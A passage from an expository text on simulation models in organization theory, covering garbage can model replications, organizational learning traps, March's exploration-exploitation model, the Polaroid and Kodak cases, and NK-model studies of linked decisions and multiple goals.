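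More broadly, Bendor and colleagues thought the verbal theory itself was too weak a foundation for scientific progress. They thought its problems had grown worse as March and Olsen built it into their "new institutionalism", an approach that explains politics through the rules and habits of institutions. They called for a fundamental overhaul.

Olsen replied the same year that their rescue was alien to the spirit of the work. Fioretti and Lomi report his argument that he and his colleagues deliberately designed the program so that people and problems moved in lockstep, to convey how members of an organization keep meeting the same problems without solving them. That is a fair account of the program's purpose, but it concedes that the lockstep was written into the rules and was not a discovery, although the 1972 article lists the tendency of people and problems to follow each other among the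 properties that emerged from the simulations.

### Building it again

Fioretti and Lomi therefore tested whether the results would hold without the lockstep. In their version, participants, problems, solutions and choice opportunities are four kinds of agent that move at random over a grid. If a participant, an opportunity and a solution land on the same square and no problem is there, the organization decides by oversight. If there is a problem, it decides by resolution, provided the participants' ability multiplied by the solution's efficiency is enough for the problem's difficulty. Otherwise the agents on the square are stuck until an opportunity moves away with a problem.

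Five of the eight properties that they took from the 1972 article held up:

- Organizations decide mostly by oversight.
- They do worse as problems get harder.
- Many problems stay unsolved for a long time.
- Participants keep meeting the same problems.
- Important opportunities are the least likely to solve anything.

Under one set of conditions, about 63 per cent of participants' encounters with problems were repeat encounters, compared with 13 per cent for opportunities and 16 per cent for solutions.

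The other three properties did not hold up. The new model did not favour important problems, for example, and the choices left unmade were not concentrated among the most and least important. It also reversed some of the original model's implications for managers. In the 1972 model, restricting which choices a problem could enter tended to reduce the number of unsolved problems, but in the 2008 model it increased the number sharply. A companion paper, *The garbage can model of organizational choice* (2008), concludes that some of the original results may be artifacts of modelling choices, while the basic insights hold over a wide range of conditions.

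That may be too generous to the basic insights. Fioretti and Lomi explain that oversight is so common in their model because three agents land on the same square more easily than four. Fewer problems get solved at important opportunities because fewer participants and problems may enter them. Both explanations are sound, but they imply that the results follow almost directly from the rules, much as they did in 1972 because of the lockstep. Such programs also contain mistakes. The notes for a later release of their code in the Computational Model Library list several corrected bugs, mainly in the handling of decisions that involve several agents.

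Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, produced, with considerable difficulty, what they describe as an almost perfect replica of the original garbage can program. They then replaced its simulated participants with people. Sixty-four volunteers in Odense and Venice played in groups of four. In each period, they saw up to eight choices on a screen and decided where to put their effort. Each group played ten runs, each with ten periods and sixteen problems. The more problems a group solved, the better its members' chance of winning €14.

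The groups made 62 per cent of their choices by flight or oversight, against 60 per cent for the simulated participants, and solved slightly more problems per run (2.98 against 2.64). The computer still moved the problems by the old rule, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks. The volunteers followed that rule only 57 per cent of the time. In 34 per cent of cases they did the opposite and went to the choice with the largest deficit.

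When Knudsen and colleagues made the simulated participants choose at random, the participants solved 6.04 problems per run, more than twice as many as under the original rule. Random choice probably helps because it leaves some participants working on hard choices while others take the easy ones. In further simulations, the number of problems solved rose with the number of participants who always went for the hardest choice.

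The experiment bears on a question that Gibbons's reading of Cyert and March left open, whether firms behave badly because their members' interests conflict or because their members' attention is stretched. The volunteers had the same goal and could see every deficit on the screen, but they still did much worse than chance. They had trouble coordinating because nobody knew where the other three would go next, and the groups showed no sign of learning over ten runs. Players said afterwards that they had confused one another by changing their approach after poor results.

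### Giving the participants preferences

In *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, Bendor and Shotts (2012) carried out part of the overhaul that Bendor and colleagues had wanted eleven years earlier. Chance still matters in their models, but people have preferences. Decisions can look chaotic in the short run, but over time they follow patterns that depend on how much members' preferences conflict, what members pay attention to and how prone they are to error. Researchers can therefore test the models' predictions.

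A disorderly decision process can still yield predictions, as a simple committee shows. Suppose three members want to spend £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000 on a project, and the committee spends the average of what those present want. If all three attend, they always spend £20,000. If two attend, they spend £15,000, £20,000 or £25,000, and if only one attends, £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000. Nobody can predict a particular decision without knowing who will attend, but one can predict that decisions will vary more when attendance is poor, and less if the members' preferences are closer together, such as £18,000, £20,000 and £22,000.

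A committee may choose £10,000 in March and £30,000 in May only because a different member attended. It can therefore reverse its preferences, which the computer program in "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" (1972) cannot do.

Bendor and Shotts also found that one of their models can generate regular patterns in time by itself, but only if people's preferences also supply some order.

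The disorder may even be useful. According to *Conflict, Chaos, and the Art of Institutional Design*, conflicting preferences and shifting participation can help an organization search for better methods by getting it to abandon a method that is only better than similar ones or that it has merely become good at using. When only the big spender turns up to a committee meeting, as happens occasionally, that member may fund a project that the full committee would never have tried.

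### Universities and governments

Cohen and colleagues applied their model to American colleges that were running short of money. They sorted the colleges by size and wealth and gave each type a load, an access structure, a decision structure and a distribution of energy that seemed plausible. They then changed these settings to represent the early and later stages of hard times. The share of choices made by resolution moved as follows:

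| Type of college | Good times | Early hard times | Later hard times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, rich | 68% | 21% | 65% |
| Large, poor | 38% | 24% | 31% |
| Small, rich | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Small, poor | 54% | 61% | 62% |

They suggested that presidents of large, rich universities would feel especially unfairly treated at first, because they had the most to lose. They also predicted that magazines in the following decade would run articles crediting presidents with bringing peace and progress to their universities. In the model, universities recover without a president's intervention, because their load lightens as they become less attractive to people with problems.

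The row for small, rich colleges is a reason not to trust the numbers too far. In good times, two new problems arrive in each of the first ten periods and together require 2.2 units. The participants have 3.3 effective units and all work on the one open choice, so they solve every problem immediately. In hard times, each pair of problems requires 4.4 units. The participants can't finish the first choice in time, a backlog starts, and no choice solves any problem for the rest of the run. A real college is unlikely to go from solving every problem to solving none because its problems became twice as hard. The model produces this result because it has a threshold and its participants mostly move together.

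Cohen and colleagues did not compare any of these figures with records from actual colleges. They claimed only some "face validity" and said that other assumptions would have led to other results. The model's resemblance to university life is also weak evidence for it, because they had based it on seven recent studies of universities.

The verbal theory has spread further than the program. Zahariadis, in *Bounded Rationality and Multiple Streams Approaches*, describes how the political scientist John Kingdon adapted it to government policy. Kingdon, who had interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport, described streams of problems, policy proposals and politics that mostly run separately until an event such as an election opens a "policy window" and somebody with a proposal ready can attach it to a problem. The lockstep objection doesn't apply to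 Kingdon's version, because it doesn't depend on the Fortran code. His version is more vulnerable to the other objection, since Knudsen and colleagues note that the verbal theory fits such a wide range of behaviour that it predicts little, and after any new law one can usually find a problem, a proposal and a change in politics that came together.

A simulation can show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a familiar pattern, such as an organization that keeps deciding things while its problems pile up, but not that a real organization follows those rules, since other rules might produce the same pattern. Testing that would require tracking how problems move between decisions, and committee minutes would be a good place to start. If flight is common, complaints should often drop off one committee's agenda shortly before it decides and appear on another's soon afterwards.

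## Simulations of organizational learning and its errors

The volunteers in the garbage can experiment played ten runs and got no better. Real organizations usually improve with practice, at least when they make the same thing many times. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. The nth airframe cost roughly C₁n⁻ᵃ in labour, where C₁ is the labour cost of the first and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, this cost falls by about a fifth each time the number built doubles. If the first airframe took £100,000 of labour, the second would take about £80,000, the fourth £64,000 and the eighth £51,000.

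*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organizations as learning by turning past lessons into routines, repeated patterns of action that people follow without making a new decision each time. People use a routine more after it meets its target and less after it misses. This takes much less foresight than maximizing profit, and it often works. But people who respond sensibly to results can still settle on a worse method, or keep changing methods for no good reason.

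### The cost of being good at something

Suppose a workshop earns 6 a year from a method its staff know well. A new method would earn 4 a year for two years while the staff learn it and 9 a year after that.

| Year | Old method | New method | Old method, total | New method, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The new method is ahead by the end of the fourth year and gains another 3 every year. But a manager who tries it for one year and picks whichever method did better last time compares 4 with 6 and returns to the old method. If she repeats the trial every ten years, after the staff have forgotten what they learnt, she will get the same result. Levitt and March call this a competency trap, in which people stay with an inferior method because practice has made them good at it.

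The workshop chooses consistently, since it always prefers the old method, but it earns less than it could. A second workshop that started with the new method would earn 9 and never change either. The two workshops differ only in the method they started with, though an outsider might think they wanted different things.

Managers don't always fall into this trap. If the new method earned 7 even before the manager had practised it, the manager would switch at once, and Levitt and March note that an old routine is unlikely to survive when a much better one is available. The risk falls when people learn a new method quickly and rises when they choose quickly between methods. Levitt and March's familiar examples of the trap are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine. It is hard to prove that either is a trap, because nobody has practised the alternatives as much.

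The same numbers can produce the opposite problem if the managers want at least 8. The old method disappoints them, so they try a new one, which earns 4 in its first year. They replace it with another, which also earns 4, and so on. Any of these methods might have reached 9, but the managers drop each one too soon. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, call this the failure trap. They say it happens because most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly at first, and people lower their targets more slowly than they raise them. An exceptionally good idea or a quick cut in the target can end the cycle.

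### Lessons from luck

Managers in both traps read their results correctly, whereas in superstitious learning they draw lessons from results that their own actions did not cause. Levitt and March thought this most likely when results barely depend on what anyone does. In a boom almost any sales method meets its target, so a firm becomes attached to whichever method it was already using. In a slump no method meets the target, so the firm tries one after another without success. In booms and slumps alike, people feel strongly that they are learning.

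Targets that follow results closely have a similar effect. Suppose a firm has two sales methods that work equally well, and its sales vary at random around a steady average. It changes methods whenever sales fall below last year's. Sales will fall in about half of all years, so the firm will switch methods every two years on average, and each switch will seem justified. These switches are preference reversals, since only chance changed the results.

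People in a firm may also draw opposite lessons from the same bad year. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or on circumstances, while their opponents do the reverse. Supporters of a failed policy tend to think the firm didn't pursue it hard enough. Groups that lose such arguments often keep their own version of what happened, and Levitt and March point out that these versions begin to matter when power shifts. The firm may then go back to a method it had abandoned, even though no one has learned anything new about it.

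Luck can mislead people even when results do depend on their choices. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) studies the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Suppose one option always yields 4 and another yields 0 or 10 with equal chance. The risky option averages 5, so it is better for anyone who doesn't mind the variation. A learner who tries it once and drops it after a 0 will end up with the worse option half the time.

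The error lasts because people stop learning about an option once they drop it. Someone who overrates the risky option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it drops it and never learns otherwise. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners who choose a disliked option less often instead of dropping it. They still gather less evidence about the options they underrate, so the bias remains.

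The learner is less likely to give up the risky option wrongly if he tries it more times before judging it. If he tries it four times and drops it only if the average is below 4, he wrongly gives it up 31 per cent of the time. With ten tries, he does so 17 per cent of the time. Denrell and March accordingly found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning leads to more risky and novel choices. But the extra tries reduce the learner's total payoff when the option really is bad. If it paid 10 only one time in five, it would be worth 2 on average, and ten tries would yield about 20 less than taking the sure 4 every time. One try would yield about 2 less.

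A company may therefore turn down risky projects because its managers had a bad first experience with them, rather than because it prefers caution. Another company with identical managers and better luck would take the risks.

### Short sight

Levinthal and March thought that learning from experience makes people overlook distant times, distant places and failures. The competency trap is an example of overlooking distant times. Ford became so good at making the Model T cheaply that it had to shut its factory for a long time to change over to the Model A.

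People at the bottom of a firm can also learn so well that people at the top don't have to. When American military spending falls, for example, the sales managers of an arms manufacturer may find buyers abroad. That is sensible, but it also hides the firm's dependence on selling weapons, a problem the directors may need to face.

Levinthal and March used "distant places" to mean the larger system to which a learner belongs. A firm that tries something new suffers the consequences if it fails, but its competitors can copy it if it succeeds. Each firm therefore often does best by waiting for others to experiment, but if all firms wait, none of them develops anything new to copy.

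Organizations also hide failures from themselves by promoting successful people. Suppose 80 managers each launch three products, and every launch has a 50% chance of success, whoever runs it. About ten managers will succeed all three times. If the company promotes those ten, its senior managers will never have had a launch fail, and they will probably overestimate the next launch's chance of success.

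Rare events cause a related error, which can make people too confident or not confident enough. Most people who work in nuclear safety never see a disaster, so they are likely to overestimate their ability to prevent one. Most scientists never make a major discovery, so they are likely to underestimate their chances of making one.

### March's model of exploration and exploitation

The learners so far have mostly been single managers. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) examines what happens when the members of an organization learn from one another. March used "exploration" for trying new possibilities and "exploitation" for using and refining known ones. An organization that only explores has many half-developed ideas and isn't very good at anything, while one that only exploits gets stuck with what it knows. Exploitation brings results sooner and more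 reliably, so people who learn from results tend to do too much of it. According to *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* (Kavanagh, 2011), March's article was by then the seventh most cited in management and organization studies.

March's model has 50 members and an organizational code, meaning the beliefs that an organization teaches through its rules, procedures and training. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. For each fact, a member believes 1 or −1, or has no opinion, which counts as 0. Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts with no opinion on anything. Two things then happen in every period:

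1. Members learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁.
2. The organization revises its code by copying the members who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code about a fact, the code may change to their view. It stays as it is with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

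For example, if eight of the better-informed members disagree with the code and five agree, k is 3. When p₂ is 0.5, the probability that the code changes is 1 − 0.5³, or 88 per cent. When p₂ is 0.1, it is 27 per cent.

Nobody in the model checks beliefs against the facts, so both knowledge and mistakes spread only by copying. Members and the code become more alike until they agree about everything, and then nothing changes, even if their shared beliefs are wrong.

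March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and found that the code ended up with by far the most knowledge when the organization revised it quickly and members learned from it slowly (a low p₁). The code can improve only by copying people who differ from it, and slow learners stay different for longer. Suppose the true value of a fact is 1, but most of the better-informed members happen to be wrong about it, and the code adopts −1. Only two members still believe 1. If p₁ is 0.9, there is an 81 per cent chance that both give up the true belief in the next period, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 1 per cent. Meanwhile the code improves on other facts, so fewer members know more than it does, and those who still do are more likely to be right about this fact too.

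A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast ones benefited most, by adopting the improved code. March noted that the right mixture is therefore hard to reach, because nobody has an obvious reason to be a slow learner.

New recruits can have the same effect. In March's model, each member left with a fixed probability per period and was replaced by someone with random beliefs. Recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. But when members learned quickly from the code, modest turnover still improved it, because an occasional recruit was right about something everyone else had wrong. When members learned slowly, there was already enough disagreement, and turnover only reduced knowledge.

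He also let the facts change. Each of the 30 had a 2 per cent chance of changing per period, so about three changed every five periods. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then got worse until it was no better than chance. With 10 per cent turnover per period, it stayed moderately accurate.

When all members of an organization agree, its decisions are as consistent as they can be, because they don't depend on who is in the room. In March's model, the organization can also learn nothing more at that point, because disagreement among members is its only source of new knowledge.

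The second half of March's article concerns competition to finish first. Suppose a firm always scores 6, while each of its rivals scores 0 or 10 with equal chance, for an average of 5. Against one rival, the steady firm wins half the time. Against five, it wins only when all of them score 0, which happens one time in 32. If it had gambled like the others, with ties decided by lot, it would have won one time in six. Practice tends to raise a firm's average result and make its results more consistent, so it can reduce the firm's chance of winning against many competitors.

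One difficulty with the model is that slower learning always gives better results once everyone agrees, which is hardly a balance between exploration and exploitation. A trade-off appears when time matters, because slow learners take longer to agree and a firm may not be able to wait. Another difficulty is that March assumed the organization can tell which members are better informed, even though nobody can observe the facts. In a real firm, identifying those members may be the hardest part. If the company in the earlier example copied the beliefs of its ten promoted managers, it would be copying people who had succeeded by luck.

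*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* added several features of real organizations to March's original simulation. It supports his result that a little turnover makes up for members learning too quickly from the code. Letting people experiment freely also helped a great deal, up to a point. The study is a useful check on the model, but it shares the original's basic design, so the agreement is little evidence that real firms learn this way.

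### Departments that learn at the same time

In March's model, every member has the same facts to learn. Departments in a firm have different jobs, and each can change the results that the others are trying to learn from. Suppose marketing starts a new campaign in the same month that production changes to cheaper packaging. The campaign raises profit by 3 and the packaging reduces it by 5. Both departments see profit fall by 2 and go back to what they did before, so the firm loses a good campaign. If the campaign had raised profit by 5 and the packaging had reduced it by 3, profit would have risen by 2, and both departments would have kept their changes, including the bad one.

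If marketing had made its change first and production had followed a month later, each would have learned the effect of its own change. When both change at the same time, each can misjudge its effect, even if the two changes don't influence each other, because both departments judge themselves by the same number.

Lounamaa and March (1987), in *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team*, modelled a team of two members, who revise their beliefs about each other from experience, and a coordinator, who adjusts how closely the members are coordinated. Learning improved the team's performance a good deal, but it often went wrong when all three were learning at once, when members were biased about who had caused a result, or when they misread what had happened. Lounamaa and March suggested that teams should learn more slowly, change fewer things at the same time and adjust the size of their changes.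 The size of a change matters because results also vary for other reasons. If profit moves up or down by 4 in an ordinary month, one month's figures are not enough to tell whether a campaign added 3.

This gives sequential attention a use that Cyert and March did not stress. The company that kept switching between high and low prices suffered from its unresolved conflict, but it was also changing one thing at a time. Levinthal and March make this point and add that separate departments help in the same way. However, separation can also delay the discovery of problems. A factory with a large stock of half-finished parts may take weeks to discover a faulty machine. Without the stock, everyone notices immediately that something is wrong, but it is harder to work out what.

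Knudsen and Srikanth (2014), in *Coordinated Exploration*, used a simulation to test whether more communication helps two specialists search together, such as engineers designing a windmill blade. One wants the blade strong and the other wants it light and curved. When a design fails, neither can tell whose idea was wrong, so one may drop a correct belief and the other may keep a false one. Knudsen and Srikanth call this mutual confusion. Sharing more knowledge reduces it, but the two then encourage each other to search an ever smaller range of designs. Slow learning, which helps in March's model, widens the range again but brings back the confusion.

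### Polaroid

Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, had a long run of success to learn from. According to Davies's *Technology & Strategy*, a set of MIT lecture slides, its sales grew 23 per cent a year and its profits 17 per cent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Its managers believed that the money was in film and that cameras served to sell it, as razors serve to sell blades. They also believed that large, long-term research projects led to great products that would create their own demand, so they saw little need for market research.

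Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied in depth how Polaroid responded when photography moved from film to digital imaging. Earlier work in their tradition had explained slow adaptation mainly by firms searching close to what they already do. Tripsas and Gavetti looked at how managers' beliefs and the company's skills shaped each other. Managers who believed in the razor-and-blades model, in which the company sells cameras to make money on film, would have seen little profit in a digital camera because it uses no film.

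Polaroid did make its money from film, so its belief about film wasn't superstitious. It was a correct lesson about a business that was disappearing, and after decades of growth nobody had much reason to question it. Yet a company that cared only about profit, without such habits of thought, might also have hesitated to sell a product that would destroy its film sales. Economists have often explained the caution of established firms this way.

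A single case can show that a mechanism is possible and trace how it led from managers' beliefs to their decisions, but it cannot show how common the mechanism is, especially since researchers are drawn to dramatic failures. Kodak, Polaroid's larger rival, explored new technology extensively and still went bankrupt. In *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova (2023) examined internal documents, annual reports and other records from the half-century before the bankruptcy and found "limited evidence of inertia". Kodak had invested heavily in research over many years, sold several digital products, bought firms with promising imaging technology and set up separate units to develop its own.

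## Simulations of divided search over linked decisions

Polaroid's managers could not judge a digital camera by itself, because the company made its money from the film its cameras used. Many business decisions are linked in this way, so the right answer to one depends on the answer to another. Management researchers study such decisions with the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to describe how genes affect one another.

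### Peaks

In the NK model, a firm makes N yes-or-no decisions. Each decision contributes to the firm's payoff, and the size of the contribution depends on that decision and on K others. The program draws a random number, usually between 0 and 1, for each possible combination of those decisions. If K is 2, each contribution depends on three decisions, which have eight combinations, so the program draws eight numbers for it. The firm's payoff is the average of its N contributions.

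Ten decisions with two options each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, forms of the firm. Researchers picture the payoffs as heights on a landscape, where two forms are neighbours if they differ in one decision. The simulated firm usually searches locally, changing one decision at a time and keeping each change only if it raises the payoff. It stops at a local peak, a form that no single change can improve. The highest peak is the global peak.

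If K is 0, the best choice for each decision does not depend on the firm's other decisions, so there is only one peak and local search always finds it. If K is 9 and N is 10, changing one decision replaces every contribution, so a form's payoff is unrelated to its neighbours' payoffs. A form is a peak if its payoff is higher than those of its ten neighbours. The chance of this is one in eleven, so such a landscape has about 93 peaks on average.

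A furniture maker with two linked decisions shows how a firm gets stuck. The design department decides whether to sell tables assembled or flat-packed, and the delivery department decides whether to use the company's vans or the parcel post. Profits are in millions of pounds:

| | Vans | Parcel post |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled | 5 | 3 |
| Flat-packed | 3 | 8 |

The company now sends out assembled tables by van. If only the design department changes, the company pays for large vans to carry small boxes. If only the delivery department changes, tables arrive broken. Either way profit falls by 2, the department goes back to its old method, and profit returns to 5, although it could be 8 if both departments changed.

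Someone who thought of changing both would escape at once. But a firm with ten decisions has 45 pairs to consider, and one with thirty has 435. Some improvements need three or four changes together. The departments might also escape by luck, if both ran their trials in the same month. Simultaneous changes confused the marketing and production departments in the earlier example of learning, but here they would help.

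The furniture maker isn't inconsistent. Every change it keeps raises the same number, so it can never go in a circle.

In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), Daniel Levinthal used such a model to show that a firm's initial form can have a lasting effect, because on a landscape with several peaks, the starting point influences which one the firm finds. Suppose four furniture makers start out, one in each cell of the table. Two are already on peaks and stay there. The other two earn 3 and can improve by changing either decision. If they take the first improvement they find, as a satisficer would, each is as likely to end at 5 as at 8. Two companies with the same goal and starting point may therefore adopt opposite policies.

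Levinthal also simulated a changing environment in which weak firms fail. Firms whose decisions had many links failed at high rates, and survival among them was strongly associated with a successful "reorientation". Firms with few links didn't need one, because they could adapt a step at a time. The result concerns only reorientations that succeeded, so it doesn't show that attempting one is likely to help a firm in trouble.

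### Departments with their own scores

Both of the furniture maker's departments judged their trials by the company's profit. Departments often have goals of their own, and then the firm may never settle on a stable set of decisions.

Suppose a cosmetics company sells an expensive brand and a cheap one, and each brand's manager chooses plain or ornate packaging for it. The manager of the cheap brand earns a bonus when the two designs match, because shoppers then associate her brand with the expensive one. The manager of the expensive brand earns a bonus when the designs differ.

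| Step | Expensive brand | Cheap brand | Bonus goes to | Next to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Plain | Cheap | Expensive |
| 2 | Ornate | Plain | Expensive | Cheap |
| 3 | Ornate | Ornate | Cheap | Expensive |
| 4 | Plain | Ornate | Expensive | Cheap |

After step 4 the cheap brand goes back to plain packaging and the company is back where it began. If each redesign costs £50,000, each round of four costs £200,000. This is another money pump without a broker. Both managers have consistent preferences and all the relevant information, yet no ranking of the four states fits the company's behaviour, because the company pays to leave each state for the next.

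The bonuses alone produce the cycle, without any assumption about landscapes. If the company paid both managers according to its total profit, and the packaging made no difference to that total, the redesigns would stop. But a shared goal has a drawback, since the furniture maker's departments already had one and the company was stuck at 5.

### Dividing the firm for a while

Departmental goals can get a firm off a poor peak. Suppose the furniture maker divides its profit between the two departments, and each now cares only about its own share:

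| Form | Design's share | Delivery's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled, vans | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Flat-packed, vans | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Flat-packed, post | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Assembled, post | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The design department changes to flat-packs to get 3 instead of 2. The delivery department, which now gets nothing, changes to the post and gets 6. Design then returns to assembled tables to get 3 again, and delivery returns to vans. The company cycles through all four forms and averages 4.75, which is less than it would have got by staying with the first.

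Suppose head office takes back both decisions partway round and then always makes the single change that raises total profit most. The company ends at 8 from any form except the first. Local rationality moves the company off its old peak, and central control then keeps it on a better one.

Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, simulated firms searching for better combinations of activities after a change in their environment had made such combinations available. They compared a centralized firm that made decisions only for the firm as a whole, a decentralized firm whose two divisions decided independently, and a firm that started out decentralized and later reintegrated. When links among activities were pervasive, neither the centralized nor the permanently decentralized firm did well. The temporarily decentralized firm had the highest long-term performance,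 because it avoided poor combinations early on and could still coordinate its divisions later.

They applied this to established firms facing the Internet. Such a firm might run its online business separately for some years and then bring it back in. An observer who saw only the two reorganizations would suspect that the firm was indecisive. Earlier we saw a firm waste money by moving its purchasing from the regions to head office and back. Whether the furniture maker's return to its first form is also a waste depends on what its departments discover in between and on when head office steps in. If head office steps in just as the company returns to its first form, profits are stuck at 5 again, after dropping to 3 along the way.

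### What a boss adds

Rivkin and Siggelkow (2003), in *Balancing Search and Stability*, asked how the parts of an organization's design depend on one another. In their simulation, they varied whether a hierarchy reviewed subordinates' proposals, whether the firm rewarded subordinates for their department's results or the whole firm's, and how it divided decisions among departments. They also varied two features of the setting, the pattern of links among decisions and how much information managers could handle.

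They found that a successful firm has to search widely for a good set of decisions and then keep it. Anything that widens the search usually makes a separate source of stability more valuable. The furniture maker's departmental shares, for instance, are useful only if somebody eventually stops the departments from changing their decisions. A chief executive who vetoes every change that lowers total profit would do that, but if she starts while the company is at 5, she keeps it there. Rivkin and Siggelkow likewise identified circumstances in which a hierarchy worsens long-term performance.

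They also set limits on the conventional wisdom that a firm needs less supervision if its subordinates are capable and paid for firm-wide results. The furniture maker shows one way this can fail. Suppose it is sending flat-packs by van and earning 3, and both departments want the highest total profit. Design sees that going back to assembled tables would raise profit to 5, and Delivery sees that changing to the post would raise it to 8. If both act in the same week, the company ends up posting assembled tables and still earns 3. If both then correct the mistake in the same week, it is back to flat-packs in vans. Although the departments agree completely about the goal, somebody has to tell one of them to wait.

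In *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) concluded that links among decisions can trap a firm before its managers have explored widely enough, and that one job of an organization's structure is to prevent this. In *When exploration backfires*, Siggelkow and Rivkin (2006) showed that letting junior managers explore more can reduce exploration by the firm as a whole and lower its performance, even in environments that call for broad search. This happens when decisions in one department affect another and junior managers choose which options their superiors see.

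Suppose a department has ten possible plans and may send two to the chief executive, and the best plan for the firm is the department's fourth favourite. If the department studies all ten, it sends up its two favourites, and the chief executive never sees the best one. If it has time to study only three, picked at random, the best plan reaches her 27.5 per cent of the time, because the three sometimes include that plan and at most one of those the department prefers. If the department's choices affected nobody else, its favourite would also be the firm's best plan, and studying all ten would be better.

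### Too many goals at once

A single department can get stuck in much the same way if it has several goals. The economist Michael Jensen argued that a manager who must maximize current profit, market share and future growth at once cannot make a reasoned decision. Meyer reported in 2002 that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level performance measures. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, asked how firms manage with so many.

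Ethiraj and Levinthal were interested in conflicts that remain when everyone wants the same thing. All the members of a drug company may want the highest long-run cash flow, but a chemist can't calculate what one more molecule would add to it. The firm therefore sets her a simpler target, such as a number of molecules or patents. Improving on one such target doesn't always improve another. A salesperson may have a customer whose needs the current product mostly meets and next season's product would meet better. If he sells now, the customer may be disappointed, and if he advises waiting, she may buy from a competitor. Ethiraj and Levinthal also cite studies that found slightly negative correlations, between −0.14 and −0.23, among financial measures of the same firm, such as return on assets and total return to stockholders.

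Ethiraj and Levinthal adapted the NK model so that each decision could affect several unrelated goals. Their simulated firms got stuck because managers could find no change that improved performance on the full set of goals. This happened even when employees' decisions were not linked, and it got worse as links increased.

The odds for a firm with ten decisions show why. Suppose it starts in a random form and accepts only changes that help every goal. The chance that none of the ten possible changes qualifies, so that the firm never moves at all, is as follows:

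| Number of goals | No links (K = 0) | Every decision linked (K = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 6% | 27% |
| 3 | 26% | 49% |
| 5 | 73% | 80% |

When no decisions are linked, each change has an even chance of helping each goal, so it helps all five goals one time in 32. The chance that none of the ten changes helps all five is (31/32)¹⁰, or 73 per cent. When every decision is linked, each change gives the firm a new random score on every goal, and a firm that starts with a good score on even one goal will find that score hard to beat.

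Three remedies got the simulated firms making changes again. Managers could pursue one goal and ignore the rest, each department could have a different goal, or the whole firm could pursue one goal for a time and then switch to another, as in sequential attention. The benefits extended to the full set of goals, including those that managers were ignoring. For example, a firm that scores 50 out of 100 on each of five goals keeps an average of 50 if it makes no changes. If it raises one score to 75 while changes in the others roughly cancel out, its average rises to about 55.

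Ethiraj and Levinthal's example of taking goals in turn is Komatsu, the Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment. Its chief executive, Ryoichi Kawai, concentrated on quality in the early 1960s to compete with Caterpillar, the American market leader. He turned to cost reduction from 1965 to 1970, to international expansion in the 1970s, back to costs late in that decade, and to a wider product line in the early 1980s. The return to cost-cutting followed a global slowdown, a relevant change in circumstances, so it need not reflect a preference reversal. The case shows that a large company can pursue goals in turn, but not that doing so caused Komatsu's success.

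The remedies assume that managers can't weigh one goal against another. Ethiraj and Levinthal support this with evidence that people struggle to do so even with money, since they keep separate budgets for clothes and entertainment. If a manager knew how much customer satisfaction was worth a point of growth, she could combine all her goals into one score, and having many of them would no longer keep her from acting. The simulated firms could also neglect a goal indefinitely. In Cyert and March's coalition, the members who care about that goal might leave before the firm attended to it.

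A firm that takes its goals in turn may undo this year what it did three years ago, but in these simulations it performs better than the frozen firm, which never contradicts itself because it never changes anything.

### People on the landscape

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, tested in a laboratory whether people search as the simulations assume. They asked volunteers to find good combinations of choices in a task based on the NK model, and varied the task's complexity.

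The volunteers behaved much as the theory of aspiration levels predicts. After a success they stayed close to the combination they already had, and after failures they gradually tried combinations further away. Complexity affected how they searched only through the results they got, so a person who had many failures searched widely.

The volunteers also explored too much, giving up on small improvements too early. If only one of ten possible single changes would help, someone who tries four and then starts afresh elsewhere has a 60 per cent chance of missing it. Levinthal and March had expected learners to make the opposite error, refining what they know for too long. The experiment doesn't refute them, because the volunteers had no customers, trained staff or established methods to give them a reason to keep refining what they had. They also had no departments or bosses, so the experiment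 tests the assumption about search but none of the claims about structure.

### How much depends on the landscape

Ethiraj and Levinthal gave good reasons for using the NK model. It represents links between decisions directly, scientists in several fields know its properties, and researchers can compare their results with earlier ones. But studies that share a model also share its assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

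Most of these results depend on links between decisions. Without links there is only one peak, so a firm's starting form has no lasting effect, and temporary decentralization doesn't help because the firm can't get stuck on a lower peak. Junior managers' exploration backfires only when the links cross departmental boundaries. The freeze can happen without links, but only if the goals are unrelated or opposed. If whatever pleased customers also cut costs, five goals would be no harder to pursue than one.

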